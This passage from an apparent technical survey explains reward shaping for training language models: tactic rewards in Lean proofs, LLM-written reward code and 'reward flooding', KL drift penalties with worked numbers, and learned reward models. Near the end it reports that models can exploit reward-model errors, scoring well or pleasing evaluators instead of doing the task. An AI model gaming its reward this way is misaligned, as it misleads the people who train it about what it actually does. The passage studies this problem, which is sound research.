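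With 64 attempts per problem on the MiniF2F benchmark, the model solved 59.2 per cent of problems when trained with tactic rewards and 57.9 per cent when rewarded only for complete proofs. On the ProofNet benchmark, both versions solved 19 per cent. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same reward of −0.1, the model still solved 58.7 per cent of MiniF2F, so knowing where the first error occurred explains little of the gain on that benchmark.

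Lean also cannot check whether a valid step is useful. In one failed proof, the model derived correct but unhelpful facts and then called an automatic procedure that could not handle the problem. Only that call received the larger penalty. The probability of completing the proof would have shown the lack of progress, but it is hard to estimate.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models also write reward functions for other agents. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. Two kinds of failure were frequent. In "reward flooding", the agent accumulates bonuses without finishing the task. In the other, the code contains a mistake about the environment, such as what a field in its input means. More rarely, the reward is too weak to have any effect.

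To repair such rewards, the program trains an agent briefly, measures its success rate and prompts the language model to revise the code. The program issues one of its warnings when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. In a grid with a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without shaping and 97.6 per cent with a revised reward. In a grid with lava, shaping lowered the success rate from 64 per cent to 38 per cent with the first reward the model wrote and to 54 per cent after revision.

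The cause of the improvement is less certain than its size. Wang and colleagues also tested three language models on two tasks, giving each model the same advice about failures before its first attempt. None of the six differences between one attempt and repeated revision was significant after correction for multiple tests. A good initial prompt may therefore provide much of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues state that these rewards have no guarantee of policy invariance. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which route is best. Their revision procedure relies on measured task success, the kind of check that Bahrpeyma places in G4.

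*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) derives a potential from the language model's feedback. It argues that developers should either use this construction or justify departing from it. It also notes that well-known systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, which have language models write reward code, do not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. A one-time bonus is easy to convert into a potential. The language model can specify a potential of 0.2 once the agent has a key, and ordinary code can compute the differences in potential between steps and return the potential to 0 at the end of the episode. A mistake by the language model may then slow learning, but it cannot change the optimal policies.

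### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers often add a penalty when the trained model moves away from a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. They maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to the trained model's answers. It is 0 when the models are identical. The penalty deliberately changes the optimum, and one can calculate how. The optimal probability of an answer y is proportional to

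(probability under the reference model) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose the two answers from before are the only ones possible, and the reference model gives the correct one a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The optimal policy multiplies these odds by exp(d/β), where d is the reward of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. With β = 0.5 and d = 1, the factor is about 7.4, so the optimal probability of the correct answer is about 0.65, compared with 1 without the penalty.

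| Reward | Lead of the correct answer | Its optimal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 0.65 |
| Plus step scores | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| Plus differences, final potential 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Plus differences, final score kept | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Task reward doubled | 2 | 0.93 |

Potential-based shaping leaves even these probabilities unchanged, since it lowers both rewards by the same amount. With a drift penalty, the optimum depends on the difference between the two rewards, so a change to the reward can alter the optimum even if it keeps the two answers in the right order. For example, doubling the reward doesn't change the optimum without the penalty, but with the penalty it has the same effect as halving β.

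The loss in task return from the penalty is also bounded. If the reference model is right with probability q, a model that writes only the reference model's correct answers has a divergence of ln(1/q) from it. The penalty therefore lowers the optimal model's success rate by at most β ln(1/q). In the example, the bound is 0.80 and the true loss is 0.35. With β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.16 and the true loss to about 0.0002.

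The formula assumes that the learner maximises the plain objective, but GRPO divides the reward part of each update by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This standard deviation shrinks as the model becomes more reliable, so the reward part grows relative to the penalty. With large groups, this would push the probability of the correct answer in the example from 0.65 towards 1.

In practice, the penalty is often small or missing. Gao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, and Kim and Yun used 0.04. *LANG* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, leaves the penalty out and calls this common practice.

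### When the reward is itself a learned guess

An invariance theorem compares R + F with R, so it is only as useful as R. For mathematics problems with known answers, R is a check of the final result. When developers train a model to be helpful, they usually have no such check, so they collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt therefore changes neither the fit to the data nor which answer is best.

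Errors in the differences between rewards do matter. If the reward model gives a fluent wrong answer 0.9 and a correct one 0.7, exact invariance preserves the wrong answer's lead of 0.2, and better shaping only helps the language model find that answer sooner. Developers want to know whether training preserves what people want, but nobody has a function that computes this, so there is no separate task reward to put in the theorem. The bounds based on reward distances don't help either, because they need a trusted reward for comparison.

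Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is a proxy and that better optimisation could make a language model exploit the reward model's errors more. They found no sign of more exploitation than in ordinary training, but did not study it fully. In a separate comparison, an automated judge preferred the answers of the model trained with attention shares 69 per cent of the time. This is evidence about the trained model, though the judge is also a proxy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that learn to score well with the reward model or please human evaluators instead of doing the task.

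A checkable reward can also be incomplete. If R depends only on the final result, an answer reached by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. Potential-based step scores leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, so they cannot rule out the faulty reasoning, and a developer who cares about the reasoning has to change R.

The drift penalty provides one guarantee that holds even when R is wrong. If all rewards lie within a range of M, the optimal model is at most exp(M/β) times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer. With M = 1 and β = 0.5, a bad answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts can appear at most about once in 1,350, however highly the reward model scores it. With M = 8 and β = 0.2, the factor exceeds 10¹⁷, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.
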